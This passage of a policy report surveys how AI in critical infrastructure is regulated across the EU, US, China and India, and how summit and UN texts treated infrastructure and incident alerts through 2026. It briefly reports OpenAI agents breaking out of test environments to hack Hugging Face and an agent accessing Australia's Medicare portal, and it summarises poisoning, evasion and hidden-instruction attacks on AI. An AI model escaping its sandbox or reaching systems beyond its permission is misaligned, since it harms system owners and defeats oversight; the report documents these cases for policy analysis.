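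The agencies recommend designs in which data flow out of the control network and no outside system has standing access to it. This suits a model that predicts when a pump will need repair, but not one that adjusts pumps, because that model has to send instructions back. The company could run the model inside the control network. Alternatively, the model could propose a schedule each afternoon for an employee to check and enter, which would also follow the agencies' advice to limit active control by AI without a human involved. The employee has time to do this because the tank takes hours to empty, but nobody could approve each command to a battery that responds to the grid within a second.

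The company must also choose the water level at which the ordinary controller takes over. The guidance gives no figure, but the company can calculate one. Suppose firefighters need a reserve of 600 cubic metres, the town uses up to 300 cubic metres an hour, and staff need two hours to reach the pumps and start them by hand. The limit should then be 600 + 2 × 300 = 1,200 cubic metres, which leaves time for a manual start if the ordinary controller fails as well. The controller should use a level sensor that the AI does not rely on, since a sensor stuck on one reading could otherwise give both the wrong level.

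### What the EU AI Act counts as a safety component

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to AI systems classified as high-risk. One high-risk category is AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, such as data centres, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This category is much narrower than the EU's list of critical sectors. It does not mention sewage or payment systems, and AI for medical diagnosis mostly comes under the rules for medical devices.

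The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimising performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The pump software should count as a safety component if a fault could empty the tank, because a hospital and firefighters might then lose their water. But the supplier could describe it as a way to save electricity, which sounds like optimisation. The supplier also has to make this judgement, and may not know how much the town relies on one tank. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the same law, adds to the uncertainty because it focuses on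 the purpose the supplier intends.

The European Commission's draft guidelines may help. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that they include examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. They also interpret an exception for systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk.

### Duties of suppliers and operators in the EU

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, document how the system works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The system must also be accurate enough for its purpose and resist attacks such as tampering with training data. For infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale, and no outside body has to inspect the system.

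The deployer is whoever uses the system, usually the utility. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers of any AI must also help their staff understand it, but since the 2026 changes they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

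A utility that uses a general-purpose chatbot to control its pumps gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and takes on a provider's duties, even if it didn't intend to. The chatbot's maker would normally have to cooperate, for example by disclosing the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. But the maker is exempt if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, as many cautious companies probably will, and the utility would then have to document a model it cannot inspect.

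These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days earlier and moved the date for infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to a table by the law firm Arthur Cox. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products. The EU says it delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems were late. This explanation is reasonable, since companies can hardly prove that they meet unfinished standards.

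But the delay will have effects long after 2027, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply, after a longer grace period, but a private utility could install a pump controller in November 2027 and run it for fifteen years without the supplier having to meet the requirements.

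### Two American orders

The US order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is dated 2 June 2026, and some of its deadlines fell in August. It directs federal agencies and places no duty on utilities or hospitals. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives, which apply only to civilian federal agencies.

The Treasury leads the new clearinghouse for software flaws, which is meant to confirm which flaws are real, decide which fixes should go out first, and coordinate searches so that participants do not interfere with each other. Infrastructure operators and AI companies take part voluntarily.

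The order also covers new AI models with advanced cyber abilities. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. A utility chosen as a partner could search its own systems for flaws before attackers had the same model.

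The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of models. Ten days after signing it, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the order. A developer might reasonably hesitate to show the government an unreleased model if that could lead to a ban, though it might also prefer to learn of objections early.

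The Congressional Research Service also notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Collecting detailed information about models and flaws in one place could also attract attackers. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for the 2027 financial year.

A second order, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), signed on 26 August, does bind companies. It concerns foreign equipment in power stations and the high-voltage grid, and mentions AI only as a reason the country needs more electricity. It prohibits new purchases and installations of equipment if the energy secretary finds that the equipment poses an undue risk and that its supplier is under the control or jurisdiction of certain foreign governments,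 such as China's. The order also covers software, maintenance and remote access, so it could apply to a Chinese company's AI for a grid control system. It probably would not apply to general-purpose models, because it excludes most products with wider uses.

The White House order on power-generation equipment would normally still allow a transformer from an ordinary German supplier, although Greig (2026), in *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns*, describes it as a ban on foreign-made technology. The energy secretary may also order utilities to disconnect or replace equipment they already have, after considering whether the grid can operate without it. The detailed rules are due by 24 December 2026.

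The order does not cover local distribution lines or water utilities. Greig reports that cyberattacks hit water utilities in at least 12 states in July 2026, and that CISA had seen malicious activity against more than 100 water and wastewater systems exposed to the internet. The advice available to utilities with such systems is still mostly voluntary.

### China and India

China regulates the operator more than the AI. Under rules from 2021, ministries designate the critical operators in their sectors, and the head of each operator has overall responsibility for security. Operators must assess their security every year, keep backups and hold emergency drills. Purchases that might affect national security must pass a government review.

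China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. It raises the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million US dollars) for the worst breaches, such as those that cause critical infrastructure to lose its main functions. A new article on AI promises stronger monitoring of AI risks but gives operators no specific duties.

China's incident-reporting rules, in force since November 2025, are among the strictest in the world. Operators of critical infrastructure must report sufficiently serious incidents within one hour, and the rules cover software and hardware faults as well as attacks. After an hour, staff at a water company might know that the supply has failed but not that an AI model caused the failure. A short deadline speeds up the response, but the authorities need a later report to learn about AI's role.

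India gives organisations six hours to report cyber incidents to its national response team. Unusually, its 2022 directions list attacks on AI and machine-learning systems among the reportable incidents.

### How the rules compare

| | Legal force | Who carries the duty | Vulnerabilities covered | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, 2025 | None | Operators, if they choose | Attack on AI, AI failure, dependence | No duty; advises adding AI to response plans |
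| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines; infrastructure duties start in December 2027 | Mostly providers, with some duties for deployers | AI failure, attack on AI | Required for serious incidents |
| US AI order, June 2026 | Binds federal agencies | Agencies; companies may volunteer | Mainly attack using AI | None |
| US grid order, August 2026 | Binds companies under US jurisdiction | Buyers and users of grid equipment | Hidden access and supply disruption, with or without AI | None |
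| Chinese infrastructure rules | Binding, with fines | Operators and their heads | Attacks and faults of any kind | Within one hour for serious incidents |

Government requirements are weakest on operators' dependence on AI. Only the voluntary guidance mentions it explicitly, and the binding rules address it indirectly, through backups or human oversight. A law could instead require each operator to run its service without AI for one day a year and record the result. An inspector could check this without knowing anything about the model.

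Ordinary security measures also protect against attacks that use AI, and some sectors, including the American high-voltage grid, already have binding security standards. The lack of a duty on operators in the American AI order is therefore less serious than it looks, although American water utilities have much weaker standards.

### Who has to hear about an incident

Suppose an AI model running a water company's pumps makes a mistake, the safeguards fail, and 20,000 people have no water for three hours. No attacker is involved and nobody is hurt. Whether the company has to report the incident depends largely on the country.

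| Rule | Deadline | Does it cover this incident? |
|---|---|---|
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Probably, if the disruption counts as severe |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Two days for disruption of critical infrastructure | Doubtful, because the disruption must be "serious and irreversible" |
| US cyber incident law of 2022 | 72 hours, once the implementing rule takes effect | No, because nobody acted without authority |
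| Australian critical infrastructure law | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | No, because nobody acted without authority |
| Chinese reporting measures | One hour for critical operators | Yes, if it is serious enough |
| Indian directions | Six hours | Probably not, because they focus on security breaches |

The 2022 American law requires the same report from electricity and water companies, but electricity companies must also tell the Energy Department about major disturbances, whatever the cause. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule that puts the law into effect. The EU is still revising its reporting rules. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, reported on 1 July that disagreement had delayed a vote on a separate bill to amend NIS2.

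The EU AI Act's test is the strangest in the table because it requires a disruption to be irreversible. Read literally, that excludes the water outage, which ended after three hours, and most blackouts. Regulators who read it this way will learn of ruined equipment but miss many failures that could reveal a faulty model. They could read "irreversible" more broadly, since an interrupted operation cannot be repeated, but an amendment would be clearer.

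The American and Australian definitions leave a different gap, because under them operators have to decide whether an AI error was a security breach. The definitions work well for intrusions, where a report lets security agencies warn other likely victims. An AI failure can also put other users of the same model at risk. A separate duty could require operators to report any AI error that interrupts an essential service for longer than a set time, whether or not it was a breach.

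### What one country cannot settle

A Californian supplier might discover a fault in the pump software it sells in thirty countries. EU governments have channels for sharing reports of cyber incidents with each other, but these give a water company in Kenya no right to a warning. The company's contract with the supplier might, if the company was able to negotiate that right. Warnings can be slow even when a large company is dealing with a wealthy government. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about its agent's access to the Medicare portal. Countries could agree on a contact point for urgent warnings and a deadline for passing them on, much as health authorities already do for disease outbreaks.

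National law is also better at excluding a foreign supplier than at keeping one. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so regulators can fine them or take their products off the market. The American grid order also works by keeping suppliers out. Neither measure helps a hospital whose foreign AI service stops because the supplier's own government ordered it to. The joint guidance does warn operators that foreign companies may have to obey instructions that conflict with a customer's interests. Operators can prepare for the loss of a supplier, but only the governments concerned can agree on a notice period before a service is cut off.

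Small operators have fewer customers among whom to spread the cost of testing AI. If testing and documenting a system costs 200,000 euros, a utility with 200,000 customers pays one euro per customer, while a utility with 2,000 pays 100. The small utility will probably do without the AI or skip the tests. If forty such utilities used the same system and shared the cost of testing, each would pay 5,000 euros, or 2.50 per customer, plus the cost of local checks. The EU simplifies the paperwork for small companies that supply AI, which helps but doesn't provide small utilities with engineers. A wealthy country can fund shared testing itself. Poorer countries may need foreign money or access to another country's test results, which will be valid only if their equipment is similar.

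### What sector regulators already do well

Many existing rules apply to the result, whatever produced it. A limit on chlorine in drinking water applies whether a technician, an intruder or a model sets the dose. Grid operators must hold reserves for the loss of a large power plant even if their forecasts come from AI. Such rules do not need rewriting each time the technology changes, and the inspectors who enforce them know the equipment. Ofgem's view that its current rules are adequate for AI is most convincing where the harm is easy to measure.

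The EU has partly accepted this argument for products. The Commission may now limit the AI Act's duties where they overlap with a product law that protects people at least as well, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This could spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it applies to products such as medical devices and not to the infrastructure category.

Rules about results work less well when the harm is slow or spread out. A water inspector who tests the chlorine every week will not notice that the night shift has forgotten how to calculate the dose, or that the plant's AI supplier also provides the model that schedules staff at the local hospital and forecasts demand for the power company. Each regulator could find its own sector in good order even though all three services relied on one company.

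## How infrastructure entered summit and United Nations texts

No national regulator can oversee a shared supplier in every country where it sells, so governments have also looked for common rules. At the United Nations in 2015, they agreed that states should not use computer networks to damage each other's critical infrastructure. Governments have given the subject much less attention at AI summits. The declarations from the first four summits, held between 2023 and 2026, do not contain the phrase "critical infrastructure", although some cover part of the subject under broader terms such as "cybersecurity".

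### Norms for attacks between states

Experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, reached agreement in June 2015. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes the risk of harmful attacks on critical infrastructure as "both real and serious" and recommends eleven norms of state behaviour. Four of them concern infrastructure or the teams that defend it:

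- A state should not breach international law by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure or impairing its service to the public, or knowingly support others who do so.
- It should take appropriate measures to protect its own critical infrastructure.
- It should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks coming from its own territory.
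- It should not harm another state's cyber emergency response teams, or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad.

The norms do not mention AI, but they concern damage regardless of the tool used. A state that used an AI agent to black out a neighbouring country would breach the norm against damaging infrastructure, just as if its officers had typed the commands. AI failures are harder to fit under the norms. The infrastructure norm covers only intentional damage that a state causes or knowingly supports, so it excludes a supplier's faulty update, even one that stops many hospitals from working. The norm on protection refers to threats from information and communications technology in general, which is broad enough to include an attack on an operator's AI system and perhaps a careless update. The norms do not address dependence.

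The norm on requests for help similarly covers only malicious acts. If criminals disrupt a hospital in Ghana from rented servers in Germany, Ghana can ask Germany to help and to stop the traffic, and Germany should respond. But Ghana has no norm to cite if a faulty model from a German supplier disrupts the same hospital, because nobody has acted maliciously.

All eleven norms are voluntary, and the experts accepted that some developing countries could not apply them until they had the capacity. The experts left each state to decide which infrastructure is critical and suggested that governments publish their categories. An American official could then see, for example, that Australia's list has no government sector.

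They also suggested a directory of people to contact about serious incidents, which the UN opened in 2024. Without one, the UN's 193 members would need 18,528 separate arrangements between pairs of countries for each to be sure of reaching every other. Governments could also use the directory to send warnings about AI, if they agreed to use it for incidents without an attacker.

The United States got the infrastructure norms it preferred into the experts' report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. The General Assembly then agreed by consensus that its members should be guided by the report (United Nations working document, 2021). G7 countries have since reaffirmed the norm against damaging infrastructure, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* says that a UN working group, which finished in 2025, set up a permanent body called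 the Global Mechanism to continue the discussion. Cyber security diplomats have therefore had agreed language on infrastructure for more than ten years, but the AI summits developed separately and adopted little of it.

### From Hiroshima to Seoul

The G7 named critical infrastructure in its code of conduct for AI developers. Its leaders published the code on 30 October 2023, after a process that Japan started as host of that year's summit in Hiroshima. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) lists risks that developers should consider when they test a model, including the capacity to "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure".

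The G7 listed the risk to critical infrastructure under health and safety, separately from offensive cyber capabilities. The separation makes sense because an AI agent that a water company has authorised to run its pumps can interrupt the supply without breaking into any system. The list also includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, bias, disinformation, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting as much as a whole city. This last risk is close to a common-mode failure.

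Under the code, testing should cover both accidental and intentional risks, which include AI failures and attacks using AI. Developers should also secure their models and data sets, which guards against some attacks on AI. But the code has no provisions for operators as such. Developers can test whether a model would set a pump wrongly, but testing the model can't show whether the night shift could manage without it.

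The code also contains an early international pledge on reporting, under which developers should share information about security risks and dangerous capabilities with each other, governments, researchers and civil society. They share it "as appropriate", without a deadline, and may protect their trade secrets. Since 2025 developers have also been able to publish answers to a common questionnaire on how they follow the code. Akinai (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, reports that 19 organisations answered in the first round and 31 by October 2026. These answers describe a company's general practices, so they do not replace a warning that a particular model has failed.

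Two days after the G7 published its code, the first AI summit opened at Bletchley Park. All seven G7 governments took part, but the summit's declaration did not repeat the code's more specific wording. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union said they were especially concerned about risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and also mentioned disinformation. An attack on a power company is a cybersecurity matter, so the declaration covers infrastructure by implication. It distinguishes intentional misuse of AI, which roughly corresponds to attacks using AI, from unintended problems of control, which roughly correspond to one type of AI failure.

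The Bletchley Declaration lists health and transport among the areas where AI is already in use and poses risks, and public services and clean energy among those where it could do good. The countries that endorsed it promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to them. Both China and the United States endorsed the declaration, which helped make it more widely acceptable than the G7 code, but also vaguer.

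Infrastructure became even less prominent at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, reproduces three texts. Ten countries and the EU agreed to a leaders' declaration and an annex on safety research, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to a ministerial statement the next day. China was not among them. The ministers singled out two severe risks: that a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight. They planned to work with companies on thresholds above which a risk would be severe without further safeguards.

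The leaders used the word "infrastructure", but in a passage on making technology environmentally sustainable. The ministers came closest to the subject in their criteria for assessing risk, which include the broader system that a model may become part of. A government could use that criterion to treat a model in a waterworks as riskier than the same model in a games company. However, the ministers mentioned welfare and health care only as services that AI could improve.

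Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 AI companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. A company could have addressed infrastructure by choosing the ability to black out a city as one of its thresholds, but nothing in the governments' texts required it to.

### Two Paris documents

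The February 2025 Paris summit showed the clearest contrast between technical agencies and leaders. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), published by France's national cyber security agency, ANSSI, also carries the names of 19 agencies from 18 other countries. It covers the security of the AI systems that organisations use and mostly leaves attacks using AI to other work.

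The agencies describe three types of attack on AI, in which an attacker alters the training data or the model (poisoning), recovers confidential data from the model (extraction), or disguises an input so that the system misreads it (evasion). ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) gives the example of a surveillance system in a secure warehouse that, after poisoning, treats anyone in clothes of a certain colour as harmless and raises no alarm. ANSSI considers such an attack particularly complex and ordinary break-ins the more credible threat for now.

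Several of the agencies' warnings apply directly to infrastructure. They consider an attack through hidden instructions especially serious where an AI system is connected to industrial equipment, because that equipment acts on the physical world. They also warn that prolonged use could leave an organisation unable to replace AI with human work when the AI fails, a risk they consider greater in critical activities. They recommend limiting the use of AI to automate critical actions and keeping a "degraded mode", a way of working without it. These warnings came ten months before CISA and its partners published their guidance on operational technology. The agencies' text covers dependence better than any other international text from the AI summits.

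According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), 58 countries signed the leaders' statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Its themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. It mentions infrastructure only as a component of AI systems, in a passage on reducing their energy use. On safety, the leaders referred to the commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, and their main addition was a promise to keep working on information integrity and transparency.

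The agencies' presentation probably came too late to change this. ANSSI presented the risk analysis on 7 February. On the same day, EU delegations received the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) in the form leaders were due to adopt a few days later. The agencies had worked on their analysis for months, so they may have influenced the statement earlier, but it does not include their points on industrial systems and fallback.

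The agencies continued their own work during the summit. On 11 February, about 250 specialists in cyber security and AI took part in a crisis exercise simulating an attack on an AI system and its supply chain. The heads of partner agencies also met. Britain's cyber agency had co-signed the risk analysis even though the British government declined to sign the leaders' statement, which suggests that governments can agree on how to secure an AI system while disagreeing about broader AI policy.

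### New Delhi, Evian and the first UN dialogue

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 drew the widest support, with ninety countries endorsing its declaration, including the United States, China and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the text, which focuses on access to AI, skills, science and economic growth. Its several mentions of infrastructure mostly refer to the computers, networks and research facilities that countries need to use AI. A "Playbook on Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure" is about keeping AI running, so it would help a hospital only indirectly, by making outages less common.

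The endorsers acknowledged AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources, which include the strain that data centres put on the grid. They proposed more efficient AI systems, which reduce the load but do not address the problem of data centres disconnecting all at once. On security, they recognised the importance of protecting AI systems and of voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text, which is about two pages long and contains no request for governments to protect essential services.

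G7 digital ministers issued a declaration on 29 May 2026 in preparation for the leaders' summit at Evian in June. According to Akinai, it covered secure AI, the adoption of AI for growth, the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector, and the safety of young people online. Resilience is the closest of these topics to critical infrastructure, though the digital sector is narrower than critical infrastructure, which also includes power grids and hospitals. At the summit, leaders discussed the "trusted partners" proposal on access to American models, which related to infrastructure mainly through cyber defence.

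The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva in July. The General Assembly had created it in August 2025 and confined it to non-military uses of AI. Its themes include safe and trustworthy systems, help for countries with little AI capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source software. Critical infrastructure is not a separate theme, but a delegate could raise the safety of AI in hospitals under the first theme or the lack of engineers in small utilities under the second. The Assembly planned for the co-chairs to summarise the discussion, so the Dialogue was not a place to negotiate commitments.

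### The call for incident alerts

In the autumn of 2026, attention turned to incidents. That July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the case just as the General Assembly opened, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier.

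On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, argued that a body responsible for peace and security should consider AI because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber security, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. One of the invited speakers raised infrastructure, which was not part of France's formal case.

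Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for fast and accurate systems for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities and threats. This is the most concrete proposal on infrastructure in the record of that meeting, because it includes operators in the exchange. The timing was awkward because Australia disclosed the Medicare portal incident the same day, and OpenAI had been slow to report it.

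The other three invited speakers also wanted some form of incident reporting. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies disclose the full record of what an agent did. In Xinhua's account, none of the three mentioned infrastructure operators. Their main concerns were biological weapons, loss of control and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries.

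BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Even so, the Center on International Cooperation notes that the two countries had reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. Governments may find it easier to agree on incident reporting than on rules, because they can accept warnings without submitting to an outside authority.

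The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. France, as chair, issued a statement that divided the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first was cyber security problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and the second was misuse by malicious actors for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. In Akinai's detailed account, critical infrastructure is not among the risks, and medicine and public services appear as areas that AI could improve.

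The ministers wanted a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them. They could build on four existing G7 groups, which bring together digital officials, national cyber security agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. Banks therefore have a specialised channel, but none of the four groups consists of energy or health officials. If an AI model used by hospitals in several countries failed, the warning would probably have to go through the cyber agencies, which deal mainly with attacks. The statement mentions the option of a new high-level group for serious, fast-moving developments that affect several sectors, but the ministers did not decide to create it.

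### What the Paris Call promises

Leaders went somewhat further on 9 November, in a text that the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists the signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China and Google are not on the list.

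The signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They call rapid alerts essential to preventing "cascading systemic risks", and they want to share timely information about serious cyber incidents and incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. The text does not use the words "critical infrastructure" or define "cascading systemic risks", which would ordinarily include both a blackout that spreads to hospitals and a panic in financial markets.

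The detailed wording is weaker than the opening commitment. The signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for reporting and no threshold for what counts as a serious incident. OpenAI could therefore have argued that its notice to Australia was "timely", though few people would have agreed.

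Suppose a company that signed the Paris Call discovers that its AI agent has entered the control network of a hydroelectric plant in Norway. The company should inform the Norwegian government, which also signed. Norway's own arrangements determine whether the plant's operator hears the same day. If the plant is in Sweden, which did not sign, the company may still send a warning, but its commitment to do so is less clear. If the fault is instead a frozen data feed in the plant's own forecasting software, the alert system might not apply, because no cyber attack or loss of control has occurred.

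The Paris Call also asks developers to be able to shut down their models. This is a sensible safeguard against loss of control, but a shutdown would cut off all the hospitals that rely on the model at once. The Call does not mention notifying customers or being able to work without AI, which the cyber agencies had recommended in Paris 21 months earlier.

G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026) calls, in its passage on Ukraine, for a reciprocal halt to attacks on energy infrastructure, to reduce disruption to heating, water and sanitation. This language on essential services is far more specific than anything in the Paris Call, although it concerns Russia's war, where the damage to power stations is visible.

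### Preparations for Geneva

The fifth AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by the Swiss federal communications office (BAKOM), lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and making sure its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The announcement does not mention power grids or hospitals, though both priorities are broad enough to include them.

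GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) gives a better idea of what people in the field want to discuss. It summarises early suggestions from a roundtable with 42 participants and from 55 written submissions. "Infrastructure" is one of the most common subjects in the summary, but it means computing power, open models and data. The concern closest to infrastructure protection is dependence on a few dominant suppliers. Contributors treat this mostly as a question of national control and choice, and do not discuss how a hospital would manage during an outage.

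The selection of contributors may partly explain this, since the roundtable included Swisscom, a telephone company, and the city of Geneva, but no grid operator or hospital. The summary also collects outside views rather than setting out a draft agenda. Its contributors repeatedly asked for practical tools, such as standard forms for incident reports and tests of AI systems. A common form for reporting an AI error that interrupts an essential service would fit that request.

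### The texts compared

The table records what each text or meeting contributed. "Implied" means that a broader term covers infrastructure without naming it.

| Text or meeting | Date | Infrastructure wording | Neighbouring concerns | Vulnerability covered | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert norms | July 2015 | Named | Crime, terrorism, supply chains, human rights | State attacks, with or without AI | Voluntary norms for states |
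| Hiroshima code | October 2023 | Named | Weapons, cyber attacks, self-copying models, bias | Attack using AI, AI failure, some attacks on AI | Voluntary testing and information sharing by developers |
| Bletchley | November 2023 | Implied ("cybersecurity") | Biotechnology, disinformation, control | Attack using AI, AI failure | Shared research and national policies |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Absent | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of oversight | AI failure, as loss of control | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
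| Cyber agencies' analysis, Paris | February 2025 | Named as industrial systems and critical activities | Data theft, suppliers, opaque models | Attack on AI, AI failure, dependence | Advice only |
| Paris leaders' statement | February 2025 | Absent | Work, energy use, access, governance | None specifically | Cooperation on AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | Absent; means AI's own infrastructure | Access, skills, growth, energy use | Security of AI in general | Voluntary platforms and principles |
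| G7, Evian | June 2026 | Implied (cyber defence) | Access to American models | Attack using AI, dependence on a foreign supplier | Discussion of "trusted partners" |
| UN Global Dialogue | July 2026 | No theme of its own | Capacity, human rights, oversight | None specifically | Summary by the co-chairs |
| Security Council | September 2026 | Named by Altman | Biological weapons, loss of control, concentrated power | Mainly attack using AI | Proposals by speakers |
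| G7 digital ministers | October 2026 | Implied (cyber security) | Weapons, loss of control | Attack using AI, AI failure | Closer coordination; new group possible |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Implied ("cascading systemic risks") | Weapons, loss of control, liability | Attack using AI, AI failure | Alerts, evaluations, shutdown mechanisms |

The texts mention attacks using AI most often, usually as part of cyber security. When they cover AI failure, they mostly discuss loss of control over a powerful model. Ordinary errors in forecasting or benefits systems get much less attention. Only the cyber agencies warn clearly that staff may become unable to work without AI.

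### How incident alerts reached the leaders

The idea of sharing information about AI threats went from technical agencies to ministers and then to leaders. In February 2025 the cyber agencies advised policy-makers to bring security agencies and AI safety institutes together to exchange information on emerging threats and align "efforts to protect critical systems". In October 2026 the G7's digital ministers called for a coordinated approach to sharing information on risks and incidents, and the working group of cyber agencies was one of the channels available to them. In the Paris Call 20 days later, leaders committed to alerts.

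| | Cyber agencies, February 2025 | G7 digital ministers, October 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to share | Emerging threats | Risks and incidents involving frontier models | Serious cyber and AI control incidents |
| What to protect | Critical systems | No particular systems, in Akinai's account | Citizens, businesses and institutions |
| If the AI stops | Keep a way of working without it | Not addressed, in Akinai's account | Developers must be able to stop it; nothing on users |

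The leaders' Paris Call almost certainly draws on the ministers' statement, because the wording overlaps. Both texts describe the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" because the models' development, deployment and impact cross national borders. Both also refer to the same international network for testing advanced AI.

The agencies' influence on the ministers is less certain. Twenty months separate the two texts, and the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents gave ministers separate reasons to want faster warnings. The agencies' place in the G7 makes some influence plausible, but the texts' shared subject does not establish it. France also led or chaired every stage, from the cyber agencies' analysis to the Security Council, the ministers' meeting and the Paris Call. The case may therefore reflect France's persistence more than the way such concerns usually reach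 the international agenda.

Altman had asked for channels that included infrastructure operators. The channels described in the Paris Call, which OpenAI signed 47 days later, do not explicitly include them. They cover exchanges between companies and government, between governments, and between AI companies. A private utility might qualify as a company under the first of these, but a public hospital would have to rely on its government to pass warnings on.

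Operators that want to be included in the Geneva text will probably have to ask early. EU delegations had a nearly final version of the 2025 Paris statement three days before that summit's main sessions began. The Geneva organisers plan a series of preparatory events, called "Road to Geneva", open to businesses and researchers as well as governments. A grid company or hospital association could use one to propose adding a right for operators to receive alerts and a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws a model.

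## Why infrastructure is discussed beside broader concerns

A grid company that asks at the Geneva summit for a right to receive alerts will share the agenda with people worried about jobs, disinformation, access to computing power and losing control of advanced AI. Hosts have given some public reasons for arranging meetings this way. Whether the arrangement is wise is a separate question that depends on an argument with five premises, the last of which is the weakest.

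### What hosts have said

Hosts usually explain why AI in general needs international meetings, but seldom why infrastructure should be one of the subjects. In the text of the Paris Call published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories argue that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. President Macron wrote the same day that the rapid advance of AI "poses real risks to our collective security", according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Both reasons would apply as much to a biological weapon as to an AI failure in a hospital.

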